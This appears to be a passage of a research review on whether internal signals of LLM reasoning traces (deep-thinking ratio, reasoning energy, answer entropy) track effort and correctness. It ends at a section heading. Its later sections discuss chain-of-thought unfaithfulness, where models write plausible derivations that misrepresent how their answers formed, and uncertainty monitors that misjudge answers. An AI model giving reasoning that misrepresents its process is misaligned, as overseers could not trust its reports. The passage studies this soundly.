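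Most of the deep-thinking ratio's remaining advantage over length comes from one model setting, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer traces were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that setting, the average correlation with accuracy is 0.75 for shorter trace length and 0.68 for the ratio.

Dividing by trace length also makes the ratio hard to interpret as effort. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B solved a geometry problem in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and failed on the same problem in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The correct trace contained about 710 deep-thinking tokens and the incorrect one about 3,850, so the failed attempt took over five times as much effort if effort is measured by the total number of these tokens.

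The same problem appears when the effort setting changes. At higher settings, GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer traces and was more accurate, but its deep-thinking ratio was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model replaces some of the work in the layers with more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

Using five groups also hides the size of the effect. Suppose the ratio rises evenly across the groups. The correlation is a perfect 1 whether accuracy rises from 58% to 62% in steps of one percentage point or from 20% to 100% in steps of 20. For individual responses, the correlation between group and correctness would be only 0.03 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. With five data points, a correlation also has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and 12 of the 32 did. Chen and colleagues averaged their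 results over 30 random seeds, so the individual correlations are probably somewhat more stable than this suggests.

Each group also mixes responses to different questions. If part of the correlation comes from differences between questions, the ratio must be higher on questions that are easier for the model, which would be strange for a measure of effort. Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem.

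### Choosing responses with Think@n

Chen and colleagues make this kind of comparison with a method called Think@n. For each question, the model writes the first 50 tokens of 48 responses. Think@n keeps the 24 with the highest deep-thinking ratio, has the model finish them, and takes a majority vote. The table compares Think@n's accuracy with that of a vote among all 48 responses and that of the same procedure with self-certainty in place of the deep-thinking ratio.

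| Model | Benchmark | All 48 | Think@n | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
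| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Think@n was never less accurate than the full vote and used about half as many tokens. But it saves tokens by abandoning half of the responses almost immediately, so any rule for choosing which ones to abandon would save about as many. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the largest gain on the AIME equalled one problem out of 30. The AIME 2025 results list two accuracies for the full vote with GPT-OSS-120B, 92.7% and 90.0%, for the same number of tokens, so the gain there is either 2.0 or 4.7 points.

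The main results don't include a vote among 24 responses chosen at random, which would be the natural comparison because it uses the same amount of compute. The results for self-certainty, which also kept 24 responses, partly fill this gap. Self-certainty was less accurate than Think@n in seven of the eight comparisons, so the choice of responses does seem to matter. Without the random vote, though, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the deep-thinking ratio selecting good responses and how much from self-certainty selecting bad ones.

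The first 50 tokens worked at least as well as the whole trace. On AIME 2025, Think@n scored 94.7% with 50 tokens, 92.0% to 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with complete traces. These scores differ by less than one problem. But the average trace had about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 are less than 1% of it. Over 50 tokens, the difference between ratios of 14% and 20% is three tokens.

It is hard to see how those tokens could measure the effort in a trace that the model has not written yet. In the geometry example, the model began both the correct and the incorrect response by writing that it had to interpret the problem and starting to set it up. The ratio might reflect early differences in how the model approaches a problem. It doesn't seem to work by selecting short traces, since the token usage implies that the selected traces were of average length or slightly longer.

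### Measuring change across a whole step

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the deep-thinking ratio reduces a trace to one number and treats each token separately. Their alternative, step-aware reasoning energy, measures how much the relationships between the tokens in a step change from one layer to the next. They don't compare its performance with the deep-thinking ratio's.

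At each layer, they calculate how similar the activations of every pair of tokens in the step are, which gives a table of similarities called a Gram matrix. They then compare the matrices of neighboring layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(*Gₗ*, *Gₗ₊₁*) = tr(*Gₗ* *Gₗ₊₁*) / (‖*Gₗ*‖ ‖*Gₗ₊₁*‖)

Here *Gₗ* is the matrix at layer *l* after centering, which removes the average of each row and column. The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results, and the denominator removes differences in overall size. CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same at both layers and lower if it has changed. For a model with *L* layers, the energy of a step is the total change:

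*E* = Σ (1 − CKA(*Gₗ*, *Gₗ₊₁*)), summed from *l* = 1 to *L* − 1

For example, if a four-layer model has CKA values of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95 for a step, its energy is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45.

Wei and colleagues calculated the energy of the steps that three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters produced on six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts. They sorted the steps into seven clusters and interpreted these as stages of reasoning, such as setting up the problem, retrieving facts and combining them into an answer.

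The energy of each stage varied widely. In Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, energy was relatively high in the early steps and lowest in the final ones. In Gemma 3 on HotpotQA and LLaMA 3.2 on StrategyQA, the final cluster often had the highest energy. Wei and colleagues suggest that the last step of a mathematics problem is easy once the calculation is done, while combining facts is demanding. However, each example uses a different model as well as a different benchmark, so the contrast could also come from the models.

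In some clusters, steps from incorrect traces had lower energy than steps from correct traces. With Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, the difference was clearest in the final steps. In LLaMA 3.2, the two groups largely overlapped in the early steps and diverged later. Wei and colleagues note that this is only a correlation and doesn't show that low energy comes before an error or contributes to it.

The clusters may also reflect a step's position in the trace more than its function. Wei and colleagues describe each step by the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the activations of all steps so far. These eigenvalues summarize how much the activations vary in different directions, and adding a step can only increase them or leave them unchanged. Unless the researchers correct for this growth, clustering will tend to separate steps with little text before them from steps with a lot. A difference in the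 "final verification" cluster might then be a difference among steps late in long traces.

### Does reasoning energy detect errors?

Wei and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to detect incorrect traces from seven features of the energy curve (such as its mean and number of peaks), five features of the cluster sequence, and the trace's token count. They measured the classifier's performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are incorrect with the share of incorrect traces that it flags.

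F1 can be high even for a method that can't tell correct traces from incorrect ones. If 83% of traces are incorrect, flagging all of them catches every error and is right 83% of the time, for an F1 of 0.91. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the F1 from flagging every trace, calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 3.2, energy | LLaMA 3.2, flag all | Gemma 3, energy | Gemma 3, flag all | Phi-4-mini, energy | Phi-4-mini, flag all |
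|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| MATH | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.769 | 0.765 |
| CSQA | 0.454 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.460 |
| StrategyQA | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.459 | 0.465 | 0.526 | 0.523 |
| HotpotQA | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| MuSiQue | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The difference averaged less than 0.001 over the 18 combinations. The only large gain was for Gemma 3 on MATH, and the only large loss was for LLaMA 3.2 on StrategyQA. With LLaMA 3.2 on HotpotQA, reasoning energy, token count and the four confidence measures all had an F1 of 0.900, probably because all six flagged almost every trace.

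This also makes it hard to tell how much token count contributes. Leaving token count out made no difference to F1 in 11 of the 18 combinations, raised F1 in four and lowered it in three, although Wei and colleagues report that adding token count consistently improves performance. Some other features, such as the number of peaks and revisited clusters, also tend to grow with the number of steps, so removing token count doesn't remove all information about length.

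Reasoning energy does better on a second score, the area under the precision–recall curve. This score measures how well a method ranks incorrect traces above correct ones, without a fixed cutoff, and its chance level is the share of traces that are incorrect. The energy classifier scored above chance in 17 of the 18 combinations. Its largest lead over chance was for Gemma 3 on MATH, where it scored 0.838 compared with 0.509. It also beat token count alone in 14 combinations, although token count is one of its features.

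The comparison with confidence measures is less reliable. On StrategyQA, all four confidence measures score an F1 of zero for every model. Wei and colleagues say that this is not an implementation error, and that choosing the best cutoff led these measures to classify every trace as correct. But they chose the cutoff to maximize F1, and flagging every trace as incorrect would have given an F1 of 0.47 to 0.58. The area under the precision–recall curve is also listed as zero, which is impossible if the test set contains any incorrect traces.

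On the other five benchmarks, mean log-probability had an area under the curve below chance in 12 of the 15 combinations. This would happen if the software treated high confidence as a sign of an error. Reasoning energy may still contain useful information about errors, but these results don't establish that it contains more than confidence does.

### Why the length of a step matters

CKA tends to be higher for short steps, which gives them lower energy. In the extreme case of a two-token step, the centered matrix always has the same pattern, with equal positive numbers on the diagonal and equal negative numbers elsewhere. CKA is therefore exactly 1 between any two layers, and the energy is 0 however much the activations have changed.

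Longer steps have a weaker version of the same bias. If each token has 3,000 activations, and the activations at two layers are random and unrelated, the expected CKA for a step of *n* tokens is about 3,000/(3,000 + *n*). This gives 0.99 for 30 tokens and 0.91 for 300, even though the layers have nothing in common. The measured change (1 − CKA) is nine times as large for the longer step.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this bias in simulations. Standard CKA showed high similarity between unrelated random data when features far outnumbered samples, while a corrected version showed none. In reasoning energy, the samples are the tokens in a step and the features are their activations, so there are usually few samples and thousands of features.

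*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the corrected version to compare language-model activations. In its tests, the standard version gave higher similarity scores after the researchers added noise or shuffled the data so that the items no longer matched. Wei and colleagues give the standard formula and describe no correction.

The size of the bias in their results is unknown. In the 28-layer LLaMA 3.2, energies of 2 to 7 correspond to an average change of 0.07 to 0.26 between layers. The random example would give a much smaller change for a typical step, so real activations must vary in far fewer than 3,000 independent directions. But if the final steps of incorrect traces are shorter, they would have lower energy for that reason alone. Recalculating the energies with the corrected version, or comparing steps of equal length, would test this.

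### What the later layers do

Even a perfect measurement of late change would not show whether that change is effort. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction for the current token, but it had little effect on the computation for later tokens, except at a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for one token and doesn't produce intermediate results that the model can use later.

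Deep-thinking tokens settle in the network's late layers. If the conclusion holds for the models that Chen and colleagues tested, these late changes affect the rest of the trace mostly through the token the software picks. A trace with many such changes would then involve more refinement of individual words, but not necessarily more reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems used deeper layers. They compared 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in a set of factual questions. They conclude that the model processes everything with a "fixed computation budget" and suggest that writing out a trace helps get around this limit.

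Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained on long reasoning traces did not use more of their layers than the models they came from, and no model used clearly more layers on competition mathematics than on everyday sentence completion. This suggests that reasoning training improves results through longer traces rather than deeper processing of each token.

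Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements behind this are not very stable. One of their logit-lens measures is the layer where the distance to the final prediction drops below half its maximum. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, that was layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 24 for competition mathematics and layer 1 for grade-school mathematics. The deep-thinking ratio also depends on where a distance crosses a threshold, so it may jump similarly.

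Curth and colleagues think these studies missed a real effect because they averaged over many tokens. They tested models on stories about families, where the answer is a single word and the difficulty depends on how many relationships the model has to combine. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The effect was clearer when the researchers trained all of a model's parameters on the task, but those models lost their general ability to produce language.

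Settling depth may therefore contain some information about difficulty when the answers compared are of the same kind and from the same model. Such a difference would be much harder to see in the deep-thinking ratio because it averages over thousands of tokens of many kinds.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) does not use the logit lens. It measures how much a model's activations change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that alter each token most. In five reasoning models, the changes were generally larger in correct traces, especially in mathematics. The difference was weaker for questions that mainly test knowledge and for models without reasoning training. Token count was again a competitive predictor of correctness, but with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the new measure still predicted correctness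 among traces of similar length.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) also corrects for length when it relates a problem's difficulty to how directly the model's activations move from the start of a trace to its end. In reasoning models, the link was clear for programming problems but small for mathematics. On a third set of problems, models without reasoning training showed it too. Changes in the activations can therefore reveal something that token counts miss, but what they reveal depends on the kind of problem.

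## When does falling uncertainty mean the model is nearing the right answer?

Falling uncertainty about the final answer is a good sign that the model is nearing the right answer mainly on questions it usually gets right. Entropy falls whenever probability concentrates on one answer, even a wrong one. Instruction tuning generally makes falling entropy a more reliable sign of correctness, but it is less reliable on harder questions and can be unrelated to correctness on questions with several valid answers.

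### Certainty without correctness

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which answer to the question is correct. Suppose a model is choosing between three answers, and its probabilities change over a few reasoning steps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability of one wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of another wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 |
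| Entropy (nats) | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Surprisal of the right answer (nats) | 0.92 | 2.30 |

The model has become much more certain, but its probability for the right answer has fallen. If that probability had risen to 0.9 instead, entropy would still have fallen to 0.33, but the surprisal of the right answer would have dropped to 0.11. The entropy curve is the same in both cases, so it may also fail to show a switch between answers.

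### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define a condition under which falling entropy would be evidence of progress. At each step *k* of a trace, they compare two quantities:

- the fall in answer entropy, δₖ = *H*(before) − *H*(after)
- the gain for the right answer, Δₖ = log(*p*(after) / *p*(before)), where *p* is its probability

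In the example above, δₖ is 0.76 and Δₖ is −1.39. The assumption is that, for every step *k* at which entropy can fall,

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] ≥ εₖ > 0

The assumption is that the probability *p* of the right answer rises, on average, at steps where entropy falls. The average is over many questions and traces, so *p* can still fall at some of these steps. The assumption doesn't apply to steps where entropy rises or stays level. If a question has several valid answers, *p* is their combined probability.

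The researchers prove that falling entropy alone doesn't guarantee that the model is nearing the right answer. Suppose the right answer and a wrong one start at 50% each, and the next step is equally likely to raise either to 90%. Entropy falls in both cases. But Δₖ, the change in the log-probability of the right answer, averages (log 1.8 + log 0.2)/2 = −0.51, because a drop from 50% to 10% changes the logarithm more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

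Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of finishing correctly has no predictable trend. Because Δₖ uses the logarithm of that chance, it can't be positive on average over all steps if the probabilities are exact. The assumption can therefore hold only if the right answer tends to become less likely when entropy doesn't fall.

Falling uncertainty can mean the model is nearing the right answer when it already favors that answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80%, one wrong answer has the other 20%, and the next step moves the right answer to 95% or 65% with equal chance. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.20 nats if the right answer moves to 95% and rises to 0.65 if it moves to 65%, so a fall always means progress in this example. If the right answer starts at 20% and moves to 35% or 5%, entropy falls only when the right answer drops to 5%. Whether falling entropy indicates progress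 may therefore depend largely on how often the model favors the right answer to begin with.

### What the theorem on training proves

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ask whether pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in large collections of text, could make its reasoning informative about the answer. Their theorem assumes that, in the training data, reading the reasoning up to some step reduces uncertainty about the answer that follows by an average amount *I*. If the model's probabilities match the training data closely enough, the model's own reasoning up to that step reduces uncertainty about its own answer by an average of at least *I*/2.

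The theorem doesn't show that this answer is right. Suppose the training data contain many solutions that add two successive 10% price rises to get 20%, although the correct figure is 21%. The reasoning predicts the answer very well, so a model that copies the pattern satisfies the theorem while becoming certain of a wrong answer.

The proof also requires the model to match the data extremely closely, because the error bound grows with the number of possible texts. With 200 tokens of reasoning and a vocabulary of 50,000, keeping even one term of the bound below 0.1 nats requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model of less than about 4 billionths of a nat. A tighter proof might relax this requirement. The current theorem shows that information can carry over in principle, but it guarantees little about real models.

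The researchers expect later training to link falling uncertainty to correctness, through fine-tuning on correct worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. They argue for this informally and acknowledge that they don't derive the assumption from any training method.

### Alignment in sixteen models

Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a simpler measure. For each trace, they calculate the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer, using 16 rollouts at each of several points. They call the average over traces the alignment coefficient. It is positive if entropy tends to fall as the right answer becomes more probable, and negative if entropy tends to fall as the right answer becomes less probable.

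They tested sixteen open models on the arithmetic word problems in SVAMP, the algebra problems in MATH, the multiple-choice science questions in ARC, and GSM8K. The table shows the six models they tested both before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.34 → 0.67 | −0.10 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.93 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.73 |
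| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.46 | −0.21 → 0.58 | −0.56 → 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.47 | −0.10 → 0.79 | −0.62 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.40 | −0.37 → 0.55 | −0.20 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.77 | −0.03 → 0.71 | −0.39 → 0.49 |

The coefficient was higher after instruction tuning in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Many base models, which lack this tuning, had weak or negative coefficients, but the two Qwen2.5 base models had strong ones on GSM8K. Pretraining alone can therefore be enough, perhaps when the data include many worked solutions.

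The paper also concludes that models optimized for reasoning have the strongest alignment. It tested only one such model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and that model didn't have the highest coefficient on any of the four datasets.

To test whether training causes the change, the researchers fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked solutions from GSM8K and found that the coefficient rose from negative to positive during training. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models, which can differ in many ways. But fine-tuning also taught the model to write its answer in a fixed format and then stop. The researchers counted every unreadable output as a "null" answer, so the coefficient could have risen just because the model produced fewer of them. Fine-tuning another copy on solutions with the same format but wrong answers would help separate the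 two effects.

The coefficient also depends on accuracy. Suppose every trace ends in near-certainty, with a correlation of 1 if it converges on the right answer and −1 if it converges on a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time then has an average coefficient of 0.8. But entropy falls in every trace, so the fall can't be used to tell right traces from wrong ones.

In a separate test by the same researchers, answer entropy in well-aligned models on GSM8K distinguished correct from incorrect traces well before the traces ended. But each model wrote only one trace per question, so this result may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

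### Did a token limit reverse the DeepSeek result?

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH, the lowest of all 64 results. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for many of the models. That explanation doesn't fit this model. In *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, solved 90.2% of MATH-500 and 87.9% of GSM8K.

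A more likely cause is that the alignment study stopped all generation after 600 tokens. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model's responses averaged 682 tokens on GSM8K but 3,674 on MATH-500. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect a related 8-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it reached a final answer on only 36% of MATH-500 problems. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, only 13% of problems needed an extra pass to obtain an answer.

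Rollouts that hit the limit usually produce null answers, and these can reverse the correlation. Suppose that early in a trace, 1 of 16 rollouts reaches the right answer and the other 15 return null, which gives an entropy of 0.23 nats. Later rollouts start closer to the end of the solution, so perhaps 6 of 16 reach the right answer. Entropy then rises to 0.66 nats while the surprisal of the right answer falls from 2.77 to 0.98 nats, so the correlation is negative even though the model is making progress.

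That example gives each rollout 600 new tokens. If the limit includes the partial trace, later rollouts have fewer tokens left, and the number that reach the answer might fall from 6 to 1. The correlation is negative in that case too.

The limit could therefore explain the reversal, although algebra problems may need fewer tokens than the average MATH-500 problem. The study's robustness checks changed the temperature, number of rollouts and token order, but only on GSM8K, so they don't rule out this explanation. Repeating the MATH measurements with a limit of several thousand tokens would show whether it is correct. Until then, the −0.77 is weak evidence that falling entropy is misleading in reasoning models.

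Other results on MATH may have the same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, had a coefficient of −0.54.

### Better alignment, worse calibration

Instruction tuning seems to improve alignment within traces, but it often worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%.

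Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) sampled 50 responses per question from models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition problems. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on both sets. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the samples gave it.

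Nakkiran and colleagues argue that these results depend on whether a model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. If it can, pretraining should correct systematic overconfidence, because lowering the probability of overrated answers would improve the model's predictions. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict this spread, because its answer depends on calculations it hasn't written yet. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so it doesn't correct overconfidence in this way.

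A tuned model can move toward the right answer more often than its base version and still be too certain of its final answers. The same entropy can then correspond to different accuracy in different models or tasks, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for another.

### Confident convergence on a wrong answer

Low answer entropy at the end of a trace is weak evidence that the answer is right. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at several points and made the model answer eight times at each point. The questions came from US mathematics competitions at six levels of difficulty. The entropy of these answers fell along similar curves at all levels and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. They therefore left answer entropy out of their analysis of which features predict correctness.

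This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding that traces whose answer entropy never rose were more often correct, but the two findings can both be true. Zhao used rollouts and looked for small rises in entropy within each trace. Two groups of traces can both end with low entropy but differ in how often it rose earlier.

A model can become falsely certain partly because its answer depends on the text it has already written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one test, the researchers repeatedly asked a model to reason further and answer again, with its earlier responses still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 100%, with no gain in accuracy. On one benchmark, traces that mentioned the eventual answer more often tended to give it a higher probability, even when it was wrong. Some of the fall in uncertainty may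 therefore come from repetition.

A model may also give the same wrong answer every time, which keeps entropy at zero throughout. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such errors were at least as common in larger models, and that four standard types of error detection performed poorly on them. A probe that drew on a second model improved detection. The gradient estimate Grünefeld and colleagues used wouldn't easily solve the problem, since it was lower for wrong final answers than for right ones.

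More reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. From the low to the high setting, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, and by 2 points for Claude. Because all of these answers were wrong, any increase in confidence would make calibration worse, so the result doesn't show that longer reasoning harms calibration in general.

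### Questions beyond the model's ability

Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B began with "maybe in 2005" and later wrote that it was fairly sure of that year, which was wrong. The model invented the detail it added, so it grew more certain without any new evidence. With more reasoning, wrong answers also tended to appear earlier in the traces and recur more often.

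The alignment coefficients on MATH also suggest that ability matters. In the table of tuned models, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 for the three larger models and from 0.01 to 0.21 for the three smaller ones. The token limit may have contributed to this gap, but we would also expect a gap if smaller models favored a wrong answer more often.

High uncertainty doesn't always mean that the answer is wrong. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers with the same meaning. It was strongly associated with a problem's general difficulty, even among problems the model had solved. A monitor with a fixed uncertainty cutoff may therefore reject many correct answers to hard problems.

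### Questions with several valid answers

When a question has several right answers, uncertainty can fall without the model becoming more likely to be right. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert and assigns a 5% probability to each of 20 suitable animals, its answer entropy is log 20, or 3.00 nats. If it then settles on a camel, entropy falls to zero, but the probability of a valid answer stays at 100%.

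Ambiguous questions can have the opposite effect, because a model may settle on one interpretation without checking what the user meant. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one too vague to answer without clarification. For the vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct, but the models almost always answered instead.

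The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, scoring each by how well it identified the responses to reject. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mix of the two. All 16 measures did worse on the last two sets than on the single-answer questions. The study didn't include reasoning models, so it's unknown how much a long trace would help or hurt.

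*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example of how an ambiguous question can mislead a monitor. One question about a number of levels had two valid answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stopped increasing. An error predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance that the model's response was wrong.

### What to check before trusting a falling curve

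Before relying on falling entropy, a user should measure how often it falls in both right and wrong traces, using questions with known answers from the intended task. Suppose a monitor accepts an answer if entropy drops below 0.33 nats, and that this happens in 95% of right traces and 75% of wrong ones. The table shows what the monitor would accept from two sets of 1,000 traces.

| Test set | Right traces accepted | Wrong traces accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
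|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 84% |
| Hard | 285 of 300 | 525 of 700 | 35% |

On the easy set, 84% of accepted answers are correct, only slightly more than the 80% from accepting every answer. On the hard set, most accepted answers are wrong, even though the monitor's acceptance rates are the same. In practice, these rates may also change with difficulty, so a test on easy questions can't replace one on hard questions.

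The test needs enough wrong traces to be informative. With only 20, a true acceptance rate of 75% could easily be measured as 65% or 85%. Sampling several traces for each question also lets researchers compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which shows whether the monitor detects anything besides difficulty.

Researchers should also count how many traces and rollouts hit the token limit or produce no readable answer, and repeat the analysis with a higher limit if many do. Questions that are vague or have several valid answers need separate treatment. Any change to the model, its training, the prompt or the sampling settings can alter the relationship between entropy and correctness, so researchers need to repeat the test after each change.

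## Do the measurements follow the process that produces the answer?

The measurements only partly follow the process that produces the answer. Researchers can often predict a model's eventual answer from its activations before it appears in the text, especially on easy questions, and changing certain activations can change the answer or how long the model keeps checking it. But a measurement can predict an answer without showing how the model reached it, and some prominent figures on early commitment depend heavily on how researchers define commitment.

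### Prediction, tracking and cause

A falling barometer predicts a storm because it tracks air pressure, and differences in air pressure cause wind. Moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the storm. Measurements of a reasoning trace can likewise support three kinds of claim: that a measurement predicts the answer, that it tracks the process that produces the answer, and that changing it would change the answer. Each claim needs its own evidence.

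| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The signal predicts the outcome | Accuracy on new traces, compared with simple measures such as length | Hard problems may affect both the signal and the outcome |
| The signal tracks an internal state | Agreement between independent ways of reading that state | The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use |
| The state causes the answer | A change to that state alone that changes the answer | Any large change may disrupt the model |

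Most results on uncertainty and effort curves are evidence only that the curves are predictive. Faithfulness is separate because it concerns the text. Suppose a prompt accidentally contains the answer to its question, and the model copies it but writes out a plausible derivation. Answer uncertainty would be low from the first step, which correctly reflects the model's state, but the text would misrepresent where the answer came from.

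### Removing or corrupting the trace

Early tests of faithfulness changed the reasoning trace and checked whether the answer changed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues made models answer from partial traces and inserted mistakes into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same without the rest of the trace, it probably didn't depend on that text. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on their traces.

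Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions with two possible answers, and took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and question set. Replacing the trace with "..." changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. A misleading trace had a larger effect. It changed more than half of every model's answers on questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism. Reasoning barely improved average accuracy on those questions, so a misleading trace can change an answer even when the model didn't need a trace to reach it.

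If a model's answer changes when its trace is replaced, that doesn't prove the model needed the trace. Gemma 2 9B answered 77.8% of sports questions correctly without reasoning. But when its trace was replaced with "...", it kept only 48% of its correct answers, so the dots themselves probably caused errors.

### Answers that form before the trace

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer in the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their probe uses the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. It predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social norms, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy on logical deduction in most of the models, so the answer on that task probably forms during the trace.

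A steering experiment tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering in random directions. This comparison is needed because random steering also flipped up to about half of the answers, the rate one would expect from guessing. The text often changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

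This shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the trace began, because the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, including the final answer. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would be a more direct test. In the one reasoning model they tried, neither kind of steering flipped many answers.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines a different choice in reasoning models, whether to call an outside tool. Probes predicted this choice with over 90% accuracy before the first token of reasoning, but accuracy then fell to a low point about 5% of the way through the trace. Steering the initial choice usually made the trace longer, with reasoning that either opposed the change or justified it.

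### When the activations and the text disagree

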